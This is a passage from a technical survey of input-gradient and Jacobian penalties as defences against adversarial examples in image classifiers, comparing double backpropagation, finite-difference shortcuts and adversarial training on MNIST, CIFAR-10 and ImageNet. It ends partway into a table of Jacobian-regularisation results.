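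and the best length is $t=\lambda\|g\|_*$. The opponent therefore moves furthest on the steepest examples, just as with a small order-2 Wasserstein budget. Finlay and Oberman's motive was that a hard limit can miss an attack that succeeds just outside it.

Two examples with gradient norms of 1 and 5 have the same average norm as two with norms of 3, but their average squared norm is 13 instead of 9. The two penalties can therefore favour different models however we tune their coefficients, unlike penalties on the squared and unsquared norms of a single weight vector.

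Including the curvature replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(1-\lambda M)$, provided that $\lambda<1/M$. (Finlay and Oberman print the remainder as $M\varepsilon^2$, but their final formula is correct for $M\varepsilon^2/2$.) This gives an upper bound on the loss minus the charge, which is exact for the linear model with squared loss. With a residual of 3, $\|\beta\|_*=3$ and $\lambda=1/36$, the plain squared penalty is 4.5 and the corrected one is 9. At $\lambda=1/18$, lengthening the attack always increases the loss by more than it increases the charge, so the worst case becomes infinite.

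For smaller $\lambda$, an adversary penalised for distance gains nothing by perturbing an example with zero residual, because the distance penalty exceeds the increase in loss for every nonzero perturbation. The squared penalty is therefore correctly zero there. Under a fixed radius, the worst-case loss on the same example is still $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$.

Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop for the claim that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to the squared $\ell_2$ penalty. But Bishop's penalty is on the slope of the model's output $f$, not of its loss. For squared error,

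$$\|\nabla_xL\|_2^2=4r^2\|\nabla_xf\|_2^2,$$

so the loss penalty disappears on a perfectly fitted example while the noise penalty remains. Robustness results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

### The average gradient norm as total variation

Averaging the first-order penalty over a dataset gives $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm. Finlay and colleagues identified this with total variation, a penalty from image restoration that integrates the size of a function's slope. Order-one Tikhonov regularisation integrates the squared slope, and a Lipschitz penalty uses the steepest slope.

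| Penalty | Rise over a width of 0.1 | Rise over a width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Tikhonov | 10 | 100 |
| Lipschitz | 10 | 100 |

Total variation depends on how far the function rises, not on how abruptly. This suits a classifier, whose output has to change somewhere between the classes.

It also matches the damage from an attack surprisingly well. If this function is the loss, the worst perturbation always moves the input to the right by $\varepsilon$. The increase, $L(x+\varepsilon)-L(x)$, integrates to exactly $\varepsilon$ over the whole line, however narrow the rise. The first-order formula greatly overestimates the increase for inputs on a steep slope and greatly underestimates it for inputs just before the slope, but these errors cancel in the integral.

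However, the cancellation depends on inputs spread evenly over the line, and the penalty uses the gradient only at the training examples. If none of them lies on the slope, the penalty is zero, even though an attack can push nearby examples over it. In a related finding, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that as training continued, the average gradient norm fell on training images but rose on test images.

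### Random and worst-case perturbations of equal length

An $\ell_2$ attack of length $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ to first order. If the input has $d$ dimensions, a perturbation of the same length in a random direction has, on average, only $1/d$ of its squared length along $g$, so its first-order effect has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt d$. The attack is therefore stronger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

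Suppose the linear model with a residual of 3 and $\|\beta\|_2=3$ has 3,072 inputs. An attack of length 0.5 raises its loss by 11.25. A random perturbation of that length typically changes the loss by about 0.16 in either direction and raises it by 0.0007 on average.

However, sensor noise usually has a much larger Euclidean norm than an attack. With independent noise of standard deviation $\eta$ in every pixel, the typical first-order effect is $\eta\|g\|_2$, regardless of the number of pixels.

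Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for decisions instead of losses. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary in a random direction is, up to constants, $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance. If the opponent can choose the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. An opponent restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore change the decision with a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one.

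For nonlinear classifiers, their proof requires a nearly flat boundary, with a radius of curvature at least $5d/m$ times the distance to it. For one random direction ($m = 1$) and 3,072 inputs ($d = 3{,}072$), that is over 15,000 times the distance. In practice, the formula worked well under weaker conditions. On four image networks, with $m$ between 1% and 25% of $d$, the measured distances were on average at most 10% larger than predicted.

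### Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

The $\sqrt d$ comparison holds the gradient fixed, but the gradient may itself depend on the size of the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied attacks that change each pixel by about the same amount $\varepsilon_\infty$ at every resolution. The corresponding $\ell_p$ radius is $\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. If the gradient entries have a typical size $a$, the dual norm is about $d^{1/p^*}a$, and the first-order damage is

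$$\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}\cdot d^{1/p^*}a=\varepsilon_\infty\,d\,a$$

for every $p$. To keep the damage constant, the entries must shrink as $1/d$.

Standard initialisation makes the gradient entries shrink more slowly. It draws each weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. For a single linear unit with $d$ inputs, the gradient entries then have size $1/\sqrt d$ and the damage grows as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of the architecture. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

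Two later papers support this result without relying on gradients alone. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that, in random networks whose layers become narrower, most inputs $x$ have an adversarial example within a distance of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on untrained networks in which the relative distance also scales as $1/\sqrt d$ in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

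Training could change the scaling, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to up to 256 pixels across by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. The enlarged images don't make this growth necessary, because a network that first averaged the copies of each pixel would have the same $\ell_1$ gradient norm at every size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy on clean images began to fall.

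Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) objected in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over each training batch. They enlarged images of handwritten digits and measured a small network's accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1, tuning weight decay separately for each image size.

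| Training | 28 pixels wide | 56 pixels | 84 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| Batch normalisation | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Weight decay | – | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Both | – | 66.2% | 65.1% |

They concluded that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension. The table supports that conclusion, but shows that weight decay is what removes the relationship. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack falls as image size increases, even when the network has no batch normalisation. With weight decay, accuracy hardly changes with image size, whether or not the network has batch normalisation. Batch normalisation separately makes the network much more vulnerable at every size. The two groups' results are compatible, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that enough regularisation removes the dependence on input dimension.

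*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) reports on 192 networks trained on three datasets of high-resolution images shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels across, since enlarging small images would add no detail. Attacks generally became easier as resolution rose, even against adversarially trained networks. If damage grew exactly as $\sqrt d$, the mean squared change per pixel needed for an attack would fall by a factor of 39 from the smallest size to the largest. On photographs of vegetable seeds, this measure of the change needed to fool a network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 30 for one adversarially trained network and 10 for a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image model.

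Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or the geometry of high-dimensional data. The CLIP result suggests that initialisation is not the whole explanation. The CLIP classifier resizes every image to 224 pixels across and uses the same frozen encoder at every resolution, so the scale of the encoder's weights cannot explain the fall. Part of the reason may be that more pixels give an attacker finer control over what the encoder receives.

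## Penalties on the gradient of the loss

Drucker and Le Cun (1991) penalised the input gradient of the loss more than twenty years before the term "adversarial example" existed. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, they used the penalty to make a network more accurate on new characters, reasoning that a small change to an input should barely change the output. They called the method double backpropagation, and most later gradient penalties use the same calculation.

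### Double backpropagation step by step

Ordinary backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers to find the derivative with respect to each weight. Continuing as far as the input gives the input gradient as well. For one training example, the algorithm is:

1. Run the network forward and compute the loss $L$.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the input, which gives $g=\nabla_xL$.
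3. Form the objective $E=L+\lambda\|g\|_2^2$.
4. Differentiate $E$ with respect to the weights $\theta$, and update the weights.

The last step needs

$$\nabla_\theta E=\nabla_\theta L+2\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}g.$$

The matrix $\partial g/\partial\theta$ has one entry for every pair of an input and a weight, so 784 pixels and 100,000 weights give about 78 million entries. A second backward pass computes the product $(\partial g/\partial\theta)^\top g$ without building the matrix, by treating one copy of $g$ as a constant vector $v$ and differentiating the scalar $g^\top v$ with respect to the weights.

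*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) notes that Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas for double backpropagation only for networks with one hidden layer, and extends them to a much wider class of networks. Most people no longer need the formulas, because software can differentiate through a gradient calculation automatically. *Chainer* (2019), which describes a framework that does this, calls it a major feature of modern frameworks but warns that a naive implementation wastes memory.

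Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reported in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* that the method significantly improved generalisation on several architectures and test sets. The gains were largest for architectures that already performed very well. The weights were also smaller than with ordinary backpropagation, so the units operated more often in the nearly linear part of their activation functions.

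The penalty does not always shrink the weights, though. For squared error with one weight $\beta$ and one example, $x=y=1$, the penalty is proportional to $\beta^2(1-\beta)^2$, which is zero at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ and peaks between them at $\beta=½$. The penalty therefore pushes a weight between ½ and 1 up towards 1, where the gradient of the loss is zero because the model fits the example exactly.

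### A shortcut with finite differences

The second backward pass takes time and memory, and Finlay and Oberman considered it impractical for large networks. They estimated the gradient norm from two values of the loss instead. First they compute the direction $d=g/\|g\|_2$ with an ordinary backward pass. Then they move the input a small distance $h$ in that direction and use

$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

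They differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights while holding $d$ fixed, which takes only ordinary backpropagation. Holding $d$ fixed is harmless to first order, since $d$ is the direction of steepest increase. The shortcut was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on networks for CIFAR-10, but only about 10% faster on smaller networks for MNIST digits.

For a linear model with a residual of 1 and $\|\beta\|_2=3$, the gradient norm is 6. With $h=0.01$, the shortcut gives 6.09. The extra 0.09 comes from the loss's curvature along $d$, so the shortcut penalises some of it too. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, because a gradient penalty protects only where the loss is nearly linear.

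For $\ell_\infty$ attacks they use $d=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. The difference approximates $\|g\|_1/\sqrt N$, so the squared penalty is approximately $\|g\|_1^2/N$. On CIFAR-10, with $N=3{,}072$, a coefficient of 1 on this penalty is equivalent to a coefficient of only 1/3,072 on $\|g\|_1^2$.

### The first tests as a defence

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation against adversarial attacks. They penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the cross-entropy gradient in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (letters). The attacks were FGSM and TGSM, a targeted version that takes one step towards a chosen wrong label. The paper plots accuracy against attack radius and compares the penalty with FGSM training at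 a radius of 0.3.

The penalty did well against transferred attacks, which an attacker computes on one network and uses on another. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to the radius of 0.3 used in that training, but the penalty usually did better at larger radii. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the defended network. The examples that fooled them also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with FGSM training worked better against white-box attacks than either alone.

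Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study with 11 people, using images that had fooled a network into predicting a target digit. They made the MNIST images with JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts the target, and the SVHN images with several steps of TGSM.

| Network under attack | MNIST: people also chose the target | SVHN: people also chose the target |
|---|---|---|
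| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% |

Attacks on the penalised network more often had to make the image look like another digit. However, the study was small and did not include adversarially trained networks.

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not measure robust accuracy under a strong white-box attack at a fixed radius. They used the multi-step attack only in the study with people, and they chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples. The weakness under one-step white-box attacks suggests that stronger ones would have done considerably more damage. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM training about tripled it.

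### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019

Finlay and Oberman tested their networks more severely, attacking 1,000 images from each dataset with PGD and three other methods, including one that uses no gradients. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The penalty is on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, and adversarial training used seven attack steps.

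| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better than the gradient penalty. That is roughly the gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 beat that penalty by almost 13 points. Training at 2/255 also beat both penalties at every radius and on clean images, so the penalty's advantage was that it took half the time.

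Under $\ell_2$ attacks, fooling the network with the strongest penalty took the largest average perturbation, 0.81 compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the adversarial training had used $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the penalised network made more errors on clean images, 20% compared with 16%.

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. Under attacks of size 2/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7% and increased training time on four graphics cards from 20 hours to 34. It used the $\ell_2$ norm, which does not match an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and this may explain some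 of the weakness. Finlay and Oberman did not have time to train a network adversarially for comparison.

Their estimated guarantees were less reliable than the attacks. For the stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but the attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

Later attacks would probably lower the accuracies too. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, AutoAttack strengthened almost all the evaluations in the original publications. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas Finlay and Oberman measured 54.0% for a different network they trained with the same settings. The ranking doesn't include the penalised networks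 of Finlay and Oberman or those of Ross and Doshi-Velez, so it doesn't show how far their accuracies would fall.

### Near adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results from almost the same penalty. They used a Swin Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. Starting from a network with ordinary pretraining, they trained for 100 epochs on

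$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1,\qquad\varepsilon=\tfrac{4}{255}.$$

The penalty uses the gradient norm that corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and double backpropagation computes its derivatives. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives a penalty weight of $1.5\varepsilon$. To first order, the rescaled objective is the worst-case loss at a radius of 6/255, which is somewhat larger than the radius of the test attack.

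The next table compares the penalty with adversarial training using three PGD steps at 4/255. Accuracy is now top-1 and is measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

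At 4/255, training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch, without using any attacked images. It still took two and a half times as long as ordinary training. Increasing the ratio of the weights from 1.2:0.8 to 1.4:0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The gap between the penalty and adversarial training grows from 0.4 points at a radius of 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as expected from a first-order approximation, whose error bound grows with the square of the radius. The comparison may overstate how well the penalty does at the smaller radii, however, because adversarial training used only a radius of 4/255.

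Stronger attacks hardly changed the result. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components fooled the network on only another 0.02% of images, and adding further attack types fooled it on another 0.08%. One of AutoAttack's methods uses no gradients and makes 5,000 queries per image. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network did less damage to the penalised network than perturbations computed on the penalised network. If the penalty had merely hidden useful gradients from the attacker, one would expect the transferred perturbations to do more damage.

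One-step adversarial training takes less compute than the three-step version, but it failed on this network. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under PGD with 100 steps. Accuracy under PGD did not collapse in this way with the gradient penalty.

### Why smooth activation functions mattered

To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50, replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no kink. They briefly retrained each modified network to recover its accuracy, then trained every version for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

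| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. A convolutional network with smooth units, trained with the penalty, also came close to adversarial training, so the transformer architecture was not essential.

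A single unit shows the difficulty with ReLU. Let the loss be $\varphi(z)$, where $z=wx+b$ and $\varphi$ is the activation function. The squared gradient penalty and its derivative with respect to the bias are

$$w^2\varphi'(z)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2w^2\varphi'(z)\varphi''(z).$$

With $w=2$ and $z=1$, a ReLU unit has a penalty of 4, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to the bias is 0. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 1 would switch the unit off and remove the penalty, but gradient descent on the penalty does not change the bias because the derivative is 0. With the SiLU function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, the penalty is 3.44 and its derivative is 2.24, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering the bias.

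In a deep ReLU network, a weight update may switch many units on or off, making the penalty jump by an amount that could not be predicted from its gradient. Etmann analysed these jumps and argued that they cause little trouble in practice when each update uses a batch of examples. However, the ReLU network's drop to 17% clean accuracy shows that they can seriously disrupt training when the penalty is strong.

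Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did train successfully, but they were less robust. Their penalty may have been too weak to cause the problem. The finite-difference shortcut may also have helped, because for a fixed direction $d$ the difference between the two losses changes continuously with the weights, even if a kink lies between the two inputs.

Smooth units could also help by reducing the curvature of a network with respect to its input, which makes the first-order approximation more accurate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) recommends them as a way to do this with little extra computation. But a poor approximation would mainly reduce robust accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy points to a problem with the optimisation.

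Even with smooth units, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Otherwise, performance collapsed because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. They suggest that the choice of optimiser may also have held back earlier work.

### Where gradient penalties stand now

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with gradient penalties are much less accurate under attack than the best adversarially trained networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their penalty on this dataset with a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The table compares their result with two entries from RobustBench's list as of April 2026. All three accuracies were measured under AutoAttack or a stronger attack at 8/255.

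| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Gradient penalty | 77.7% | 39.6% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, 100 million synthetic images | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The top entry has a far larger network and much more data, so the gap of 34 points does not measure the effect of the penalty alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a gap of only 2.5 points in their comparison, but their adversarially trained network was weak. It had 69.8% clean accuracy and 42.1% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18 from a fast form of adversarial training with 83.3% and 43.2%. Nobody in these comparisons trained a large penalised network on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain.

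The ImageNet comparison is fairer because both methods used the same network and pretraining. The strongest network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list is a larger, adversarially trained Swin Transformer from 2023, which reaches 59.6% robust accuracy at 4/255. Newer networks may have passed it. Combining the two methods added little. Training the adversarial network for one more epoch with a gradient penalty on attacked images raised its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%.

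Some other defences that shape input gradients have fared much worse under AutoAttack. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, from 2020, trains a network so that its input gradients resemble real images. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 0.3%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a related idea on ImageNet, aligning the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image. This gave 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 without an explicit penalty on the gradient's size. They conclude that robustness is a direct result of gradients resembling the image. But the gradient's size could also fall during training, so the experiment does not separate the effect of its direction from that of its size.

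The computation required still limits the use of gradient penalties. *DREG* (2026) describes double backpropagation as requiring significant computation and penalises each layer separately instead. How much computation a gradient penalty saves over adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty and eight for three-step PGD. By the same count, seven-step PGD takes sixteen.

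### Does the penalty leave class-specific weaknesses?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that gradient penalties have a built-in limitation. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$, and they read these scores as a probability density over inputs and classes:

$$p(x,i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_ie^{f_i(x)}}{Z},$$

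where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The gradient of $\log p(x,i)$ with respect to the input is then $\nabla f_i$. Penalising the gradient of the correct class's score therefore smooths the density for that class. It places no direct limit on fragile features that affect the scores of other classes. Yang and colleagues propose to penalise the gradient of $\log p(x)$ instead, which averages the gradients of all the scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities $p_i$.

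This argument concerns the gradient of a score. The cross-entropy loss for label $y$ is $-f_y+\log\sum_je^{f_j}$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_jp_j\nabla f_j-\nabla f_y=\nabla\log p(x)-\nabla\log p(x,y).$$

The loss includes the scores of all the classes but depends on them only through the predicted probabilities, so adding the same function of $x$ to every score changes the implied density but not the loss. Two classifiers with one input and two classes illustrate the difference at $x=0$.

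| Scores | Slope of $f_1$ | Slope of $\log p(x)$ | Slope of the loss for label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal to $5x$ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Log probabilities, with $p_1=1/(1+e^{-10x})$ | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If both scores are $5x$, the implied density is steep, but the predicted probabilities are constant, so no attack can change them. If the scores are instead log probabilities, the implied density is flat everywhere, even though the prediction changes quickly around zero. A penalty on the density alone would not be affected by that change, and in principle any classifier can avoid such a penalty by converting its outputs to log probabilities.

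Yang and colleagues' penalty improved robustness in tests on BlockMNIST, where each image contains a digit and a meaningless block placed at random above or below the digit. "Leakage" measures how strongly the score depends on the block, and the attack is 20-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD.

| Training | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.1% | 0% |
| Score-gradient penalty | 3.46 | 94.6% | 21.1% |
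| Density penalty | 2.26 | 93.1% | 29.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 2.31 | 99.0% | 28.1% |

The score-gradient penalty made the network much more robust but hardly reduced its reliance on the block. This supports the claim that adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee that a network ignores irrelevant features. The evidence from photographs is mixed. On celebrities' hair colour, the score-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 82.7%, close to the density penalty's 85.6%. On land and water birds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, while the density penalty gave 63.8%.

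On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Yang and colleagues report 5.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 for the score-gradient penalty and 13.4% for theirs. Both are low compared with RobustBench's best CIFAR-100 network in April 2026, which had 42.7% even at 8/255. The score-gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, which suggests it was weak, so this test is little evidence of what a stronger penalty could do.

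The ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with a severe built-in limit. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks that push an image towards particular wrong classes, and fragile features of other classes should do the most harm under these attacks. The penalised Swin Transformer still assigned 51.6% of the attacked images to the correct class out of 1,000. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the gradient of the loss, and the argument about a single class's score does not directly apply to that gradient. However, they did not test whether their network relies on irrelevant features, so it could still have a weakness like the one on BlockMNIST.

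## Penalties on the Jacobian of the outputs

A network can lower a penalty on the loss gradient by responding less to its inputs, or simply by becoming more confident. The chain rule separates these two effects. Let $z=f(x)$ be the scores for $K$ classes, which the softmax function turns into probabilities $p$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the scores, so that row $J_k$ is the input gradient of score $k$, and let $y$ have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is $p-y$, so

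$$\nabla_xL=J^\top(p-y).$$

As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches one, $p-y$ approaches zero and so does the loss gradient, however large $J$ is. A penalty on the squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ does not depend on $p-y$, so it still penalises a large $J$ when the prediction is confident and correct.

Take three classes, two inputs and

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\\-1&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

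Class 1 is correct. The table holds $J$ fixed and varies only the confidence.

| Probabilities | Squared loss gradient | Squared norm of the probabilities' Jacobian | Squared norm of the scores' Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 20 |

The Jacobian of the probabilities is $(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, so penalising it has the same weakness. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, compared the two Jacobian penalties on 2,000 training digits and found that penalising the scores worked somewhat better.

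Doubling every score leaves the decision boundaries unchanged, but in the middle row of the table it reduces the squared loss gradient from 0.1 to 0.0015 and raises the Jacobian penalty from 20 to 80. The Jacobian penalty has the opposite flaw, because halving the scores cuts it to a quarter without making the classifier more robust. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinkage, because smaller scores make predictions less confident.

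A loss-gradient penalty can still be effective even though it fades as the network becomes confident. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used one to nearly match adversarial training on ImageNet, probably in part because a network with 78% accuracy on 1,000 classes is often unsure.

### The margin divided by the slope

As with a linear classifier, robustness depends on the gaps between the scores relative to how fast they can shrink. If $c$ is the correct class, a perturbation $\delta$ reduces the gap $z_c-z_k$ by at most $\|J_c-J_k\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, to first order. The distance to the nearest decision boundary is therefore approximately

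$$d^*\approx\min_{k\ne c}\frac{z_c-z_k}{\|J_c-J_k\|_2}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the gaps to classes 2 and 3 are 2.71 and 3.11, and the row differences have lengths 3.16 and 5. The distances are then 0.86 and 0.62, so class 3 is closer than class 2 even though the model gives it a lower probability.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connected this distance to the Frobenius norm. Since $\|a-b\|_2^2\le2(\|a\|_2^2+\|b\|_2^2)$ for any two vectors,

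$$d^*\ge\frac{\min_{k\ne c}(z_c-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F},$$

which is 0.43 in the example. Minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to increase the numerator, and the penalty reduces the denominator.

The result is an estimate, not a certificate, because it uses the Jacobian only at $x$. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version that does hold away from the point. If the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most $S$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of $x$, the prediction cannot change within the smaller of $R$ and $\min_k(z_c-z_k)/(\sqrt2S)$. (Their printed definition of the score gap has a factor of $\sqrt2$ where it needs $1/\sqrt2$, which would double the guaranteed distance.)

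Checking every point in a ball is much harder than computing one Jacobian, and the Jacobian's norm can change a lot over a short distance. In the digit network that Jakubovitz and Giryes trained with the penalty, the average norm rose from 0.032 on the original images to 0.055 on images altered by an attack.

### From encoders to whole classifiers

Salah Rifai and colleagues applied a Jacobian penalty to autoencoders in 2011. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an input into a code $h$ and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. Their contractive autoencoder adds the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error. For one layer of sigmoid units with weight vectors $w_j$, this penalty is

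$$\sum_jh_j^2(1-h_j)^2\|w_j\|_2^2.$$

The penalty resembles weight decay, except that its strength for each unit depends on the input. The factor in front of $\|w_j\|_2^2$ is 0.0625 when $h_j=0.5$ and only 0.0001 when $h_j=0.99$, so a unit can reduce its penalty by saturating as well as by shrinking its weights. The reconstruction error keeps the encoder from ignoring its input altogether, because the code must still capture how real examples differ.

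Sokolić and colleagues penalised the Jacobian of a whole classifier, with the aim of reducing the gap between training and test error. For $m$ training examples on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, they bound this gap by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln2\cdot K\cdot2^{k+1}}{m}\Big(\frac{C}{\gamma}\Big)^k},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance from a training example to a decision boundary and $C$ depends on the surface. The depth and width of the network do not appear. But with ten classes, $k=10$ and $C=2\gamma$, the bound stays above 100% until there are about 14.5 million examples. It gives a reason to want large margins, but it cannot account for the error rates of real networks.

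Jakubovitz and Giryes used the penalty as a defence against attacks. They added it in a second phase of training, after the network had become accurate. On MNIST digits, this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start.

They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the nearest one. Each distortion below is the average length of the perturbations that fooled the network, as a percentage of the length of the image.

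| Training | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: distortion | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
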